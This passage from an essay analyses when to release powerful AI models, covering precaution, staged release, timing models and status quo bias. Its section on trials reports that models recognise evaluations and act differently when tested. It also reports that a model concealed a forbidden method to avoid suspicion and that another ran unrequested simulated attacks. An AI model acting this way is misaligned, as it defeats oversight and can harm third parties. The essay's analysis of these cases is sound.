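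The legal basis for precaution is less secure. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Some lawyers confine it to the environment, and others think it permits states to regulate without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge these disagreements. They favour making developers prove safety before release, but concede this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof under the treaty before it.

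Their proposal on proof is also much stronger than Principle 15. They would keep AI products off the market until the possible adverse effects are fully understood, including any threat of extinction. Nobody fully understands a current frontier model, so this would prohibit nearly every release, including those that would reduce other dangers. Their argument for a duty to regulate does not require such a ban. A state could meet that duty by requiring tests and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

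Opponents of precaution appeal to the benefits of AI. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, whereas there is no agreement that it poses an existential risk. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in 2019 that precautionary policies based on exaggerated fears would reduce innovation, economic growth and social progress. These losses are real, and a developer that ignored them would make the mistake Sunstein describes. But McGinnis treats the benefits as more certain than they are. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers with AI agents wrote far more code, but software releases did not rise by a similar amount. Expert disagreement about a danger also isn't evidence that its probability is low.

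A different objection is that precaution still requires probabilities. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a principle that would protect AI systems from suffering if there is a significant chance that they are sentient. Someone has to decide how high that chance must be and whether a given system meets the threshold. They cannot do this with confidence if researchers don't know what counts as evidence of consciousness, so the principle faces the same uncertainty it was meant to handle. Any release rule that applies above some probability of catastrophe has this problem too. The problem is less serious when the precaution imposes little burden, because taking it unnecessarily then does little harm. Checking who uses a model, for example, is a small burden compared with halting frontier development.

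Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examine the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The stakes are very high either way, since wrongly continuing development could lead to extinction and wrongly halting it would deprive people of the benefits. Barrett and colleagues expect that, when uncertainty is this great, the evidence will consist largely of theoretical arguments instead of measurements. A decision rule based on measurements would then favour continuing if they are required before restricting AI, and halting if they are required before allowing it, whatever the danger.

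## Deciding whether to wait or release in stages

So far, the developer has had to make one final choice between broad release, limited release and withholding. It could also release the model to a few people, see what happens, and decide about everyone else later. This can be worth more than any of the three options if the developer learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

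Economists first worked out this argument for decisions about wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or wait a year. The dam is worth 60 if built now and 55 if built next year. The valley is equally likely to be worth 100, perhaps because a rare species lives there, or nothing, and a survey will show which within the year. Building now brings 60 and destroys something worth 50 on average, a net gain of 10, so the dam passes a test that compares building with never building. But if the government waits and builds only if the valley proves worthless, the expected net gain is 0.5 × 55 = 27.5.

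Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached similar conclusions the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn more before committing. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example only maximises expected value.

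Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the option value of waiting can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Waiting for a report therefore has no option value if the report would not change the decision. He also found that some of the conclusions about option value need modifying when the choice is one of degree instead of all or nothing. Releasing an AI model is such a choice, because a developer can release it to any number of users.

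Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since some patients may die before a useful model reaches them. A developer therefore has to compare what it might learn by waiting with what people lose in the meantime.

### A fourth option in the invented case

Suppose the developer starts with vetted users and expands to everyone after a year if no failure appears. If the safeguards hold, this staged release gains 85,000 QALYs, which is 15,000 less than immediate broad release because most people get the model a year later. If the safeguards fail and the trial reveals it, the developer stops there and the loss is 20,000, as with limited release. At the original 10% chance of failure, the expected value is

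0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 20 = 74.5

Immediate broad release is worth 70, so the staged release is better by 4,500 QALYs.

This advantage comes entirely from the developer's ability to change course. If it expanded after a year regardless of the trial's results, a failure would lose the full 200,000 QALYs, and the plan would be worth 0.9 × 85,000 − 0.1 × 200,000 = 56,500 QALYs. The delay therefore loses 13,500 QALYs in expectation, and a trial that reveals every failure adds 18,000.

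A trial that misses half of all failures is worth only 9,000, less than the delay costs. The expected value of the staged release then falls to 65,500 QALYs, and immediate broad release is better. The trial has to catch at least 13.5/18, or 75%, of failures to justify the delay. The required detection rate depends on how likely a failure is:

| Chance that the safeguards fail | Share of failures the trial must catch for staged release to beat immediate broad release |
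|---|---|
| 5% | No trial is good enough |
| 10% | 75% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 33% |

False alarms also reduce the value of a trial. Suppose the trial catches every failure but reports a failure in 10% of the cases where the safeguards would have held, and the developer then keeps access limited, which gains 40,000 QALYs instead of 85,000. The expected value falls to 70,450 QALYs, which eliminates almost all the advantage over immediate release.

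With a reliable trial, staged release would also satisfy most of the cautious rules. Its largest regret would be 20,000 QALYs, against 60,000 for limited release, and it would still be worth 32,500 QALYs at a 50% chance of failure. Only maximin would still favour withholding, because even a trial that caught the failure could lose 20,000 QALYs. But if the trial caught only half of the failures, staged release would be worth −12,500 QALYs at the same 50% chance, and limited release would again have the highest minimum expected value.

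### What a trial can miss

A 75% detection rate may be hard to reach. Vetted users are less likely than the general public to attack the safeguards, so a trial among them is a poor test of misuse. Rare failures may appear only after far more use than the trial provides. A capable model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this recognition affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information,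 when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

Some models have also tried to hide what they did. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden method to answer an estimation question, then tried to make its result look inaccurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic discovered this during internal use, but nobody knows how many similar cases people miss.

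Because of this, a trial may be worst at detecting the failures that matter most. If it caught 90% of ordinary failures but only 30% of those the model concealed, and the two kinds were equally common, it would catch 60% overall, too few to justify the delay in the invented case. A trial that includes real work, outside attackers and close monitoring has a better chance of catching enough than one that repeats the developer's pre-release tests.

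### Learning by waiting

Sometimes people learn about a technology just because time passes. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes this in a model where each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and after a disaster some industries will be unable to switch back.

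In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is on its way is 20% at first. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly good news, and by their formula the 20% falls to about 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. An industry should switch once

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if it cannot switch back

where *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is its annual rate of arrival if so, and *η* is the chance that the industry will be stuck. At the start, these come to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. The industries with the smallest potential damage switch first, and the rest follow as *μ* falls and the new technology improves.

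The best path in the example is slow, with full adoption taking about 40 years if the new technology raises output growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth lengthens the path partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with the technology's abilities, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future more important relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth shortens the path.

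Acemoglu and Lensman stress that these figures are illustrations. Waiting gives up little in their example because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and, at the lower growth rate, is only about 6% better after ten years. The same delay would give up more if an AI model were already much more useful than what it replaced. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries adopt the technology, and they note that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

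### Learning from use

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) disputes the assumption that regulators can learn about harms while deployment waits. If they discover harms only by seeing people use AI, delay postpones the discovery as well as the benefits. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially when people can still reverse it. Sam Altman made the same argument in a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). He accepted that AI's risks are real and said the only way to deal with them properly is to "ship product and learn".

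Both arguments can be right about different harms. Letting people use a model may be the quickest way to find out that it gives bad legal advice. But a developer would not want to find out through use that a model can help someone start an epidemic, and might learn more from laboratory tests over the same period.

Even when use is the best teacher, it doesn't follow that everyone should get the model at once. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a trial whose chance of producing useful information is

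(*n*/*k*)^*α*

where *n* is the number of users in the trial, *k* is the number that would make the information certain, and *α* is less than 1. If *α* is 0.5, a trial with a quarter of the *k* users has a 50% chance of producing information. Reaching 75%, the detection rate needed in the invented case, takes about 56% of them. The first users therefore teach the developer the most, but a very small trial may still be too small.

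A developer may also want to skip a trial that society would want it to run. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of failure is 5%, while the regulator thinks it is 10%. By the developer's figures, immediate broad release is worth 85,000 QALYs, and even a perfect staged release is worth only 79,750. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes wouldn't change its mind, because it would still think the chance of failure is only 5%.

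Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes on harm don't generally work in such cases, because regulators can't observe what developers believe. They recommend that the regulator decide whether to require a limited trial, then use the results to permit wider release or order a withdrawal. This works only if the regulator can interpret the results at least as well as the developer, and few regulators can do that today.

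Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study learning by waiting and learning from use in a single model. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. In their model, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm or too much about gains. They prove that the speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

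The speed limit also gives the regulator no reason to abandon the policy later. This helps in practice because a promise to stop after a bad trial is not credible if the developer can expect to talk the regulator out of it. But the proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and estimate the benefits and harms to society, which are the hardest figures to obtain for a frontier model.

### How long to wait for better safeguards

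Waiting can reveal whether a system is safe, and researchers can use the time to make it safer. The developer therefore has to decide how much delay to accept for a given improvement in safety.

A simple model, of a kind that Bostrom lists among earlier work, considers only whether humanity survives. Until someone launches a superintelligent system, humanity faces an annual chance *h* of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. A successful launch removes that danger, but the launch itself destroys humanity with probability *p*, which falls as safety research continues. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − *p*, grows by a larger proportion each year than *h*. If *p* falls at a constant rate *r*, the best time to launch is when

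*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

Suppose *p* falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The planner should wait until *p* is just under 1%. If *p* is 50% today, that takes about 38 years. A government that fears nuclear war and puts its own annual risk of destruction at 1% would launch earlier, when *p* was about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique might then have the perverse effect of lowering *p* enough for that government to launch, but not enough for humanity as a whole to benefit.

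Bostrom's timing model has nearly the same structure, but he replaces the risk of human extinction with the ordinary risk of death for people alive now, which is about 2.5% a year based on his 40-year figure. The loss from each year of waiting is therefore 25 times as large as in the first example. If the danger of launching falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the chance that everyone dies has fallen to 19%, which takes about nine years if it starts at 50%.

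The disagreement over whether future people count therefore becomes a disagreement about when to deploy. The table gives the best delay, in years, according to Bostrom's basic formula.

| Initial chance that a launch kills everyone | Danger falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
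| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

In each row of the table, the longest delay is in the middle, where safety research progresses at a moderate pace and each extra year of waiting still makes a worthwhile difference. When progress is very fast, a year or two removes most of the danger and further waiting adds little. When progress is very slow, waiting hardly reduces the danger, and people die of other causes in the meantime. A zero in the table does not mean that a launch is safe. With an initial danger of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives a delay of zero, even though an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

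Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to speed up once an advanced system exists, because researchers can study the real system instead of weaker predecessors and can use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very fast progress, then about a year of fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause once the system exists lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, developers should also build the system sooner so that the faster progress can begin.

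Bostrom's last model adds tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its remaining danger, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five. That system would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, compared with 77% for a system with a 5% chance. The developer learns something from each result, but not enough to reliably tell the two systems apart. The best plan becomes a rule for launching after good results and continuing to work after bad ones, instead of a fixed launch date. Bostrom notes that such tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision in response to the results.

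He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit a later one, or push development towards the military or less careful countries. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden. A commitment to resume on a fixed date could force a launch before the safety work is finished.

### When waiting for near-perfection costs lives

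The clearest case against waiting for a technology to become nearly perfect comes from self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing these cars on American roads when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They calculated deaths under many combinations of assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

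A figure that large depends on earlier adoption leading to wider use and faster improvement, because the cars get safer as they drive more miles. The small initial advantage alone would save far fewer lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2017, and if cars that were 10% safer had done half the driving, they would have prevented about 1,850 of those deaths. If crashes involving early models frightened the public and delayed adoption, part of the larger benefit would disappear.

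It is also hard to learn how safe these cars are without driving them on public roads. RAND estimated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. No developer could drive that far on a test track, so requiring this proof before release would have delayed release indefinitely.

Later evidence supports early but limited use. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths. The researchers worked for Waymo, though the study was peer-reviewed. With human drivers, about 1.26 people die per 100 million miles, which works out to only 0.7 expected deaths over the distance studied. That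 is too few for the study to show whether the cars caused fewer deaths.

Waymo is one company, and it expanded city by city, so its record does not show that RAND's 10% threshold would have worked for every manufacturer. Regulators could also reverse their decisions, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor, after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian. Most AI releases are similar in that people can learn from many small failures. The comparison does not hold if the first serious failure could kill millions of people, or if nobody can withdraw the system.

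### Three staged releases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full weights that November. OpenAI (2024) recalled that it staged the release to give people time to assess the models and their effects after each stage. It saw no significant misuse and treated this as a reason for the full release.

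The nine-month delay probably did little harm, since GPT-2 had few practical uses compared with later models. But staging the release also provided less evidence than it seemed to, because each stage tested a weaker model than the next, so a lack of misuse at one stage was imperfect evidence about the following one. The Decoder attributes the lack of harm partly to alternatives that had already become available. It quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought that the staging was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent.

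Anthropic had more evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the previous model had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others access to the model to find and repair security flaws, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It planned to develop new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models of this class widely available.

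By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. The delay gave defenders time to fix flaws before the model's release, so it was useful even if the trial revealed nothing new about the model. Such repairs also change the calculation in the invented case. If the trial catches only half of all failures, but repairs during the year halve the damage from those it misses, to 100,000 QALYs, staged release is worth 70,500 QALYs, just above immediate broad release.

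The restriction put organisations that were not partners at a disadvantage, because they had to defend themselves without the model. Mint, an Indian newspaper, called the head start for defenders sensible but said Anthropic's rivals would eventually develop similar abilities. It added that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for having a uniquely powerful model, and would later charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor. These interests give outsiders a reason to check how long the restriction needs to last, though they don't make the restriction wrong.

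OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, divided mainly by type of use. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's safety policy. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it would start with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and add paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get those abilities in full. Under this plan, most users would wait only days for the model's ordinary benefits.

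Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a similar rule when regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, letting less harmful uses go ahead while the most dangerous ones wait. This approach depends on keeping the two kinds of use apart, and people may find ways around the refusals. A few days is also too short to learn much about rare failures. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version had carried out an attack nobody asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so the figure doesn't measure the risk from the public version. But the result became public more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI later shelved the planned release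 of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Which releases can be undone

OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 once it had published the weights. Mythos Preview and Astra run on computers that their developers or chosen partners control, so the developers can add safeguards, remove users or shut off access. When OpenAI found hackers working for several governments among the users of its earlier models, it cut them off. It noted that it could not have stopped the hackers if they had been running the models on their own machines.

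Restricting access to a model does not reverse all of its effects. An attacker who has used the model to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to abandon chatbots that prove harmful to learning.

The model's weights can also leak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) cites the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model and another reported by the French developer Mistral. If the weights leak during a trial, the developer may discover that the safeguards have failed but be unable to limit the damage. In the invented case, that has the same effect as missing the failure, so a trial that detects 90% of failures would justify the delay only if the chance of such a leak was below about 17%.

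## Checking the verdict for status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs that is stronger than the reasons for it justify. Once people are using a model, the present state changes from a world without it to a world with it. Assessors with this bias can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, depending on whether they judge the model before or after its release.

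### Experiments on keeping things as they are

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked students to imagine they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other students read that a large part of the inheritance was already invested in one of these four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. The share of students choosing municipal bonds was 32% when the money was not yet invested, 47% when it was already in the bonds, and 21% when it was in another option.

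The same order appeared for 17 of the 24 options that students considered in sets of four. Pooling all the questions of this kind, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

share choosing the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share when no option is in place

If two options would otherwise split people evenly, people favor the one that already exists by about 59 to 41. The advantage is smaller for options that most people prefer anyway, so the bias matters most in close decisions. In the invented case, broad release beats withholding by 70,000 QALYs when the chance of failure is 10%, but by only 10,000 when it is 30%.

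Another question resembles the choice of how widely to release a model, because both are matters of degree. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all read the same information about demand, but were given different figures for how much the previous commissioner had allotted to the town. Students who saw a figure of 100,000 acre-feet gave the town an average of 153,000, while those who saw 300,000 gave it an average of 200,000.

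The students had no money at stake, and as few as 17 saw some versions of a question. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in Harvard employees' health plans. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with 23% of those who enrolled in the previous two years. Some long-standing members may have wanted to keep a doctor they knew. Even so, only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year.

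Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original 1988 questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias in three of the questions, but not in one about the colour of a new car, which had shown a clear bias in 1988. In a question about dividing a budget between car safety and road safety, the odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current split as when another was.

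Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour would cost nothing and had a certain result. In the other questions, people could imagine drawbacks that the text did not mention, such as losing friends by moving to a new job. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a sensible response to these unstated drawbacks.

### Preferring harm by omission

Withholding an unreleased model both preserves the status quo and requires no action. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) studied the preference for inaction by asking 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent all those deaths but kill some children through side effects. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they thought the government should make vaccination compulsory.

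The vaccine saves lives on balance if it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. But 23% of the students would accept no deaths from it, and only 9% would accept nine or more. When asked to suppose that it would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted nine. Students in a related pilot study often mentioned responsibility. One wrote that if a vaccinated child died, "I would be more responsible for his death".

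Missing information also made students less willing to act. In another experiment, Ritov and Baron told students that only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine and that no available test could identify them. The overall death rate stayed the same, but 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. When the vulnerable group was instead at risk from the disease, 4 students became less willing to vaccinate and 4 became more willing. An assessor with the same habit would treat gaps in the evidence about a model's dangers as a reason to withhold it, but ignore equally large gaps in the evidence about the effects of withholding it.

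*Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated a preference for the status quo from a preference for inaction by describing changes that would happen unless someone objected. Fifty students chose between pairs of options such as insurance policies and loan terms. When a student's choice depended on which option required action, it favoured inaction 72% of the time. When it depended on which option was the status quo, it favoured the status quo 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. When every choice required an action, some preference for the status quo remained, at 62%.

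Much of what people call status quo bias may therefore be a reluctance to act. Both tendencies favour withholding an AI model before release and keeping it deployed afterwards.

### The reversal test

These experiments show a general tendency, but they can't show that a particular person's judgement is biased. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check. They developed it for the debate over enhancing human intelligence, but it applies to anything that people could increase or decrease by degrees:

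1. Someone judges that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask that person about changing it in the other direction.
3. If they think that would also be bad, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that few possible amounts are better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of these few, unless something had made it so.

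Breadth of access to a powerful model is one such quantity. Suppose a limited release already reaches a tenth of the people a broad release would reach. If an assessor thinks that widening access would be harmful and that cutting it to a twentieth would be harmful too, the assessor has to explain why a tenth is right.

The explanation could be a calculation. Suppose the loss from a failure is proportional to the number of users, while benefits grow more slowly because the people who need the model most get it first. If *s* is the share of people with access and *p* is the chance of failure, a formula that closely matches the figures for both forms of release is

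value = (1 − *p*) × 100*s*^0.4 − *p* × 200*s*

| Chance that the safeguards fail | Share of people whose access gives the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 50% | 7% |

Giving access to exactly one tenth of people is best only if the chance of failure is about 44%. An assessor who believes the chance is about that high has met the burden, but one who puts it at 10% or 20% has not. A small departure from the best share may not matter much, though. At a 30% chance of failure, access for 28% of people is worth about 25,300 QALYs, only 3,400 more than access for a tenth.

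Bostrom and Ord note that the test gives less definite results for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. The test is therefore better suited to judging whether to add another thousand vetted users than whether to publish the weights of a model that nobody outside the company has used.

### The double reversal test

A person may admit that the present amount isn't ideal but still think that the drawbacks of changing it would be too great. Bostrom and Ord answer with a story in which a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, so people take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and when it does, people will be more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would think they should add new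 poison to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is good in that case, it is hard to see why people should refuse the same therapy when there has never been any poison.

The general test has two questions. If something threatened to push a quantity in one direction, would it be good to offset the change? If the threat later disappeared, would it be good to undo the offsetting measure? Someone who answers yes to the first and no to the second has a strong reason to favour the measure even without the threat.

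For AI access, imagine that a fire at a data centre cuts off 200,000 of a model's million users for several years. The developer has spare computers elsewhere that these users can't legally use, so it gives access to 200,000 people it had turned away. When the data centre reopens, the model will have 1.2 million users unless the developer removes the newcomers. An assessor who would let them stay should explain why the developer was right to turn them away before the fire.

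The assessor may have a good explanation. During those years, the developer would have learned whether the newcomers misused the model, which it did not know when it refused them. The test reveals a bias only if the assessor would still let them stay without this new evidence.

### Withholding a model and withdrawing it

An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes a related test that works even when a choice is all or nothing. The person deciding imagines that the proposed change has already happened and considers whether to go back. For example, someone thinking of moving to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move to their present home.

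Philosophers have applied this test to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they want. Many people say they would not plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested also asking people whether they would unplug if they had been connected all along, and both suspected that most would refuse. According to the EA Forum entry, later experiments generally supported this suspicion.

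In the release decision, someone who would withhold the model should consider whether they would withdraw it if it were already in broad use, with the same gains, losses and evidence. At a 10% chance of failure, releasing the model adds 70,000 QALYs in expectation, so withdrawing it would lose 70,000. Someone who would withhold it but not withdraw it either favours the status quo or has a reason that applies to only one of the choices.

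A year of safe use would be such a reason, because it lowers the estimated chance of failure. An assessor who withholds a model at first but keeps it running a year later may be responding to that evidence rather than showing status quo bias.

### Reasons that can justify the present state

Bostrom and Ord expect many people to meet the burden. Their example of transition costs is American units of measurement. Few people doubt that the metric system is better, but changing every tool, sign and textbook might cost more than it is worth. Withdrawing a model that hospitals have built into their work could have similar costs. If withdrawal cost 15,000 QALYs by itself, it would be worthwhile only when

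200*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > 15, or *p* > 38%

Without that cost, the cut-off is a one-third chance of failure. It would therefore be consistent to withhold an unreleased model with a 35% chance of failure but keep the same model running if people already depended on it. However, these costs are temporary, while a model's benefits or harms may last, so the costs cannot justify a large gap between the two verdicts indefinitely.

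Irreversibility can also justify waiting if the developer will learn something useful in the meantime. The same reasoning might favour suspending a released model while the developer investigates a warning sign, since a developer that hosts its own model can usually suspend it and restore it later.

Uncertainty is a weaker reason against release than it first appears. Bostrom and Ord argue that unexpected results can be good as well as bad, and imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or medicine. The example depends on hindsight, because a tribe that died out after such a change could not have served as an illustration. In the invented case, a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, so risk counts against release. But an assessor who relies on that risk should be equally worried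 about a model already in use.

Another possible reason to favor the status quo is that people have adapted to present conditions. Evolution has probably brought the human heart close to the best size for the body, because people with badly proportioned hearts were less likely to survive. No similar process has selected the present breadth of access to AI, which depends largely on commercial plans and the supply of computers. Banks and hospitals may have built their security around the models that attackers have now, but this is a reason to expand access at a pace they can match.

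The hardest reason to assess is the moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. If they are right, a developer may have a stronger duty to prevent its model from hurting people than to cure patients who would have been ill anyway.

Ritov and Baron reject the distinction when the decision-maker knows the consequences of both choices. Suppose an action would kill 5 people and inaction would let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone's chance of death is twice as high if nobody acts, so everyone would prefer the action. This argument is strong for a vaccine that protects the same children it endangers, but weaker for an AI release that helps one group and endangers another, because the people in danger would not prefer it.

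Bostrom and Ord leave these moral limits outside their argument, which concerns only whether the consequences are good. A comparative welfare test also gives no extra weight to harm that someone causes. An assessor who thinks such harm deserves extra weight should state this as a separate moral reason, so that others can dispute it, instead of raising the estimated loss.

### Clarke, Cohen and Nebel

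Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's description of the reversal test needs changing and that the burden of proof the test imposes needs clarifying. He also thinks that they overlook a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

If an assessor in a release decision can't explain why present access is best, others have reason to suspect bias, but this doesn't show that wider access would be better. The assessor may have a reason that is hard to put into words, or narrower access may be better. Access also involves more than the number of users, because a developer can vary who uses a model, for which tasks, and with what safeguards. A test that considered only the number of users would miss that someone could oppose both adding and removing users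 but support stricter limits on using the model for cyberattacks.

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that it is wrong to destroy something valuable just to replace it with something slightly better. Someone who cares about an old building has a reason to keep that building, and a slightly finer one on the same site would not fully make up for its loss. This preference for existing things is limited, because a large enough improvement can still justify replacing them.

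Cohen's argument could support protecting a craft, a language or a way of teaching that a new AI system would replace. It does not support keeping present levels of disease and fraud, which have no value to conserve. It is therefore a reason to look closely at what a release would destroy, but not a general reason to withhold models.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. If the rationality of preferences depends only on a person's own point of view, such as whether the preferences fit together, Nebel thinks this bias cannot plausibly be called irrational. On other theories, rationality depends on what is really valuable, and according to one of these, it is rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. Nebel thinks this view may justify the bias and also explains some common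 moral beliefs.

He begins with Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its recipe. Most people had preferred the sweeter new drink in blind tests, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that the old one was outselling it by three to one a few years later. If loyal customers valued the old drink because they had grown up with it, their choice was not a mistake about taste.

Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of attachment. In an experiment they describe, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. The students may have become fond of what they had. But judging consequences for millions of people is a different task from choosing a drink. An assessor should include the distress people would feel at losing something when estimating their welfare, but should set aside the assessor's own fondness for the present.

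### Is precaution only status quo bias?

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein used this psychology to explain why strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to give clear advice. People tend to feel a loss from their present state more strongly than a missed gain of the same size (loss aversion), so they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers it would have removed. The vaccine experiments support this explanation, since missing information affected the students' choices only when it concerned the vaccine.

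But some advocates of precaution would pass the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord give a parallel from the debate over human enhancement. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he values openness to what parents have not chosen, and he seems to think that parents already control their children too much. He wants them to have less control than they do now, so status quo bias does not explain his view.

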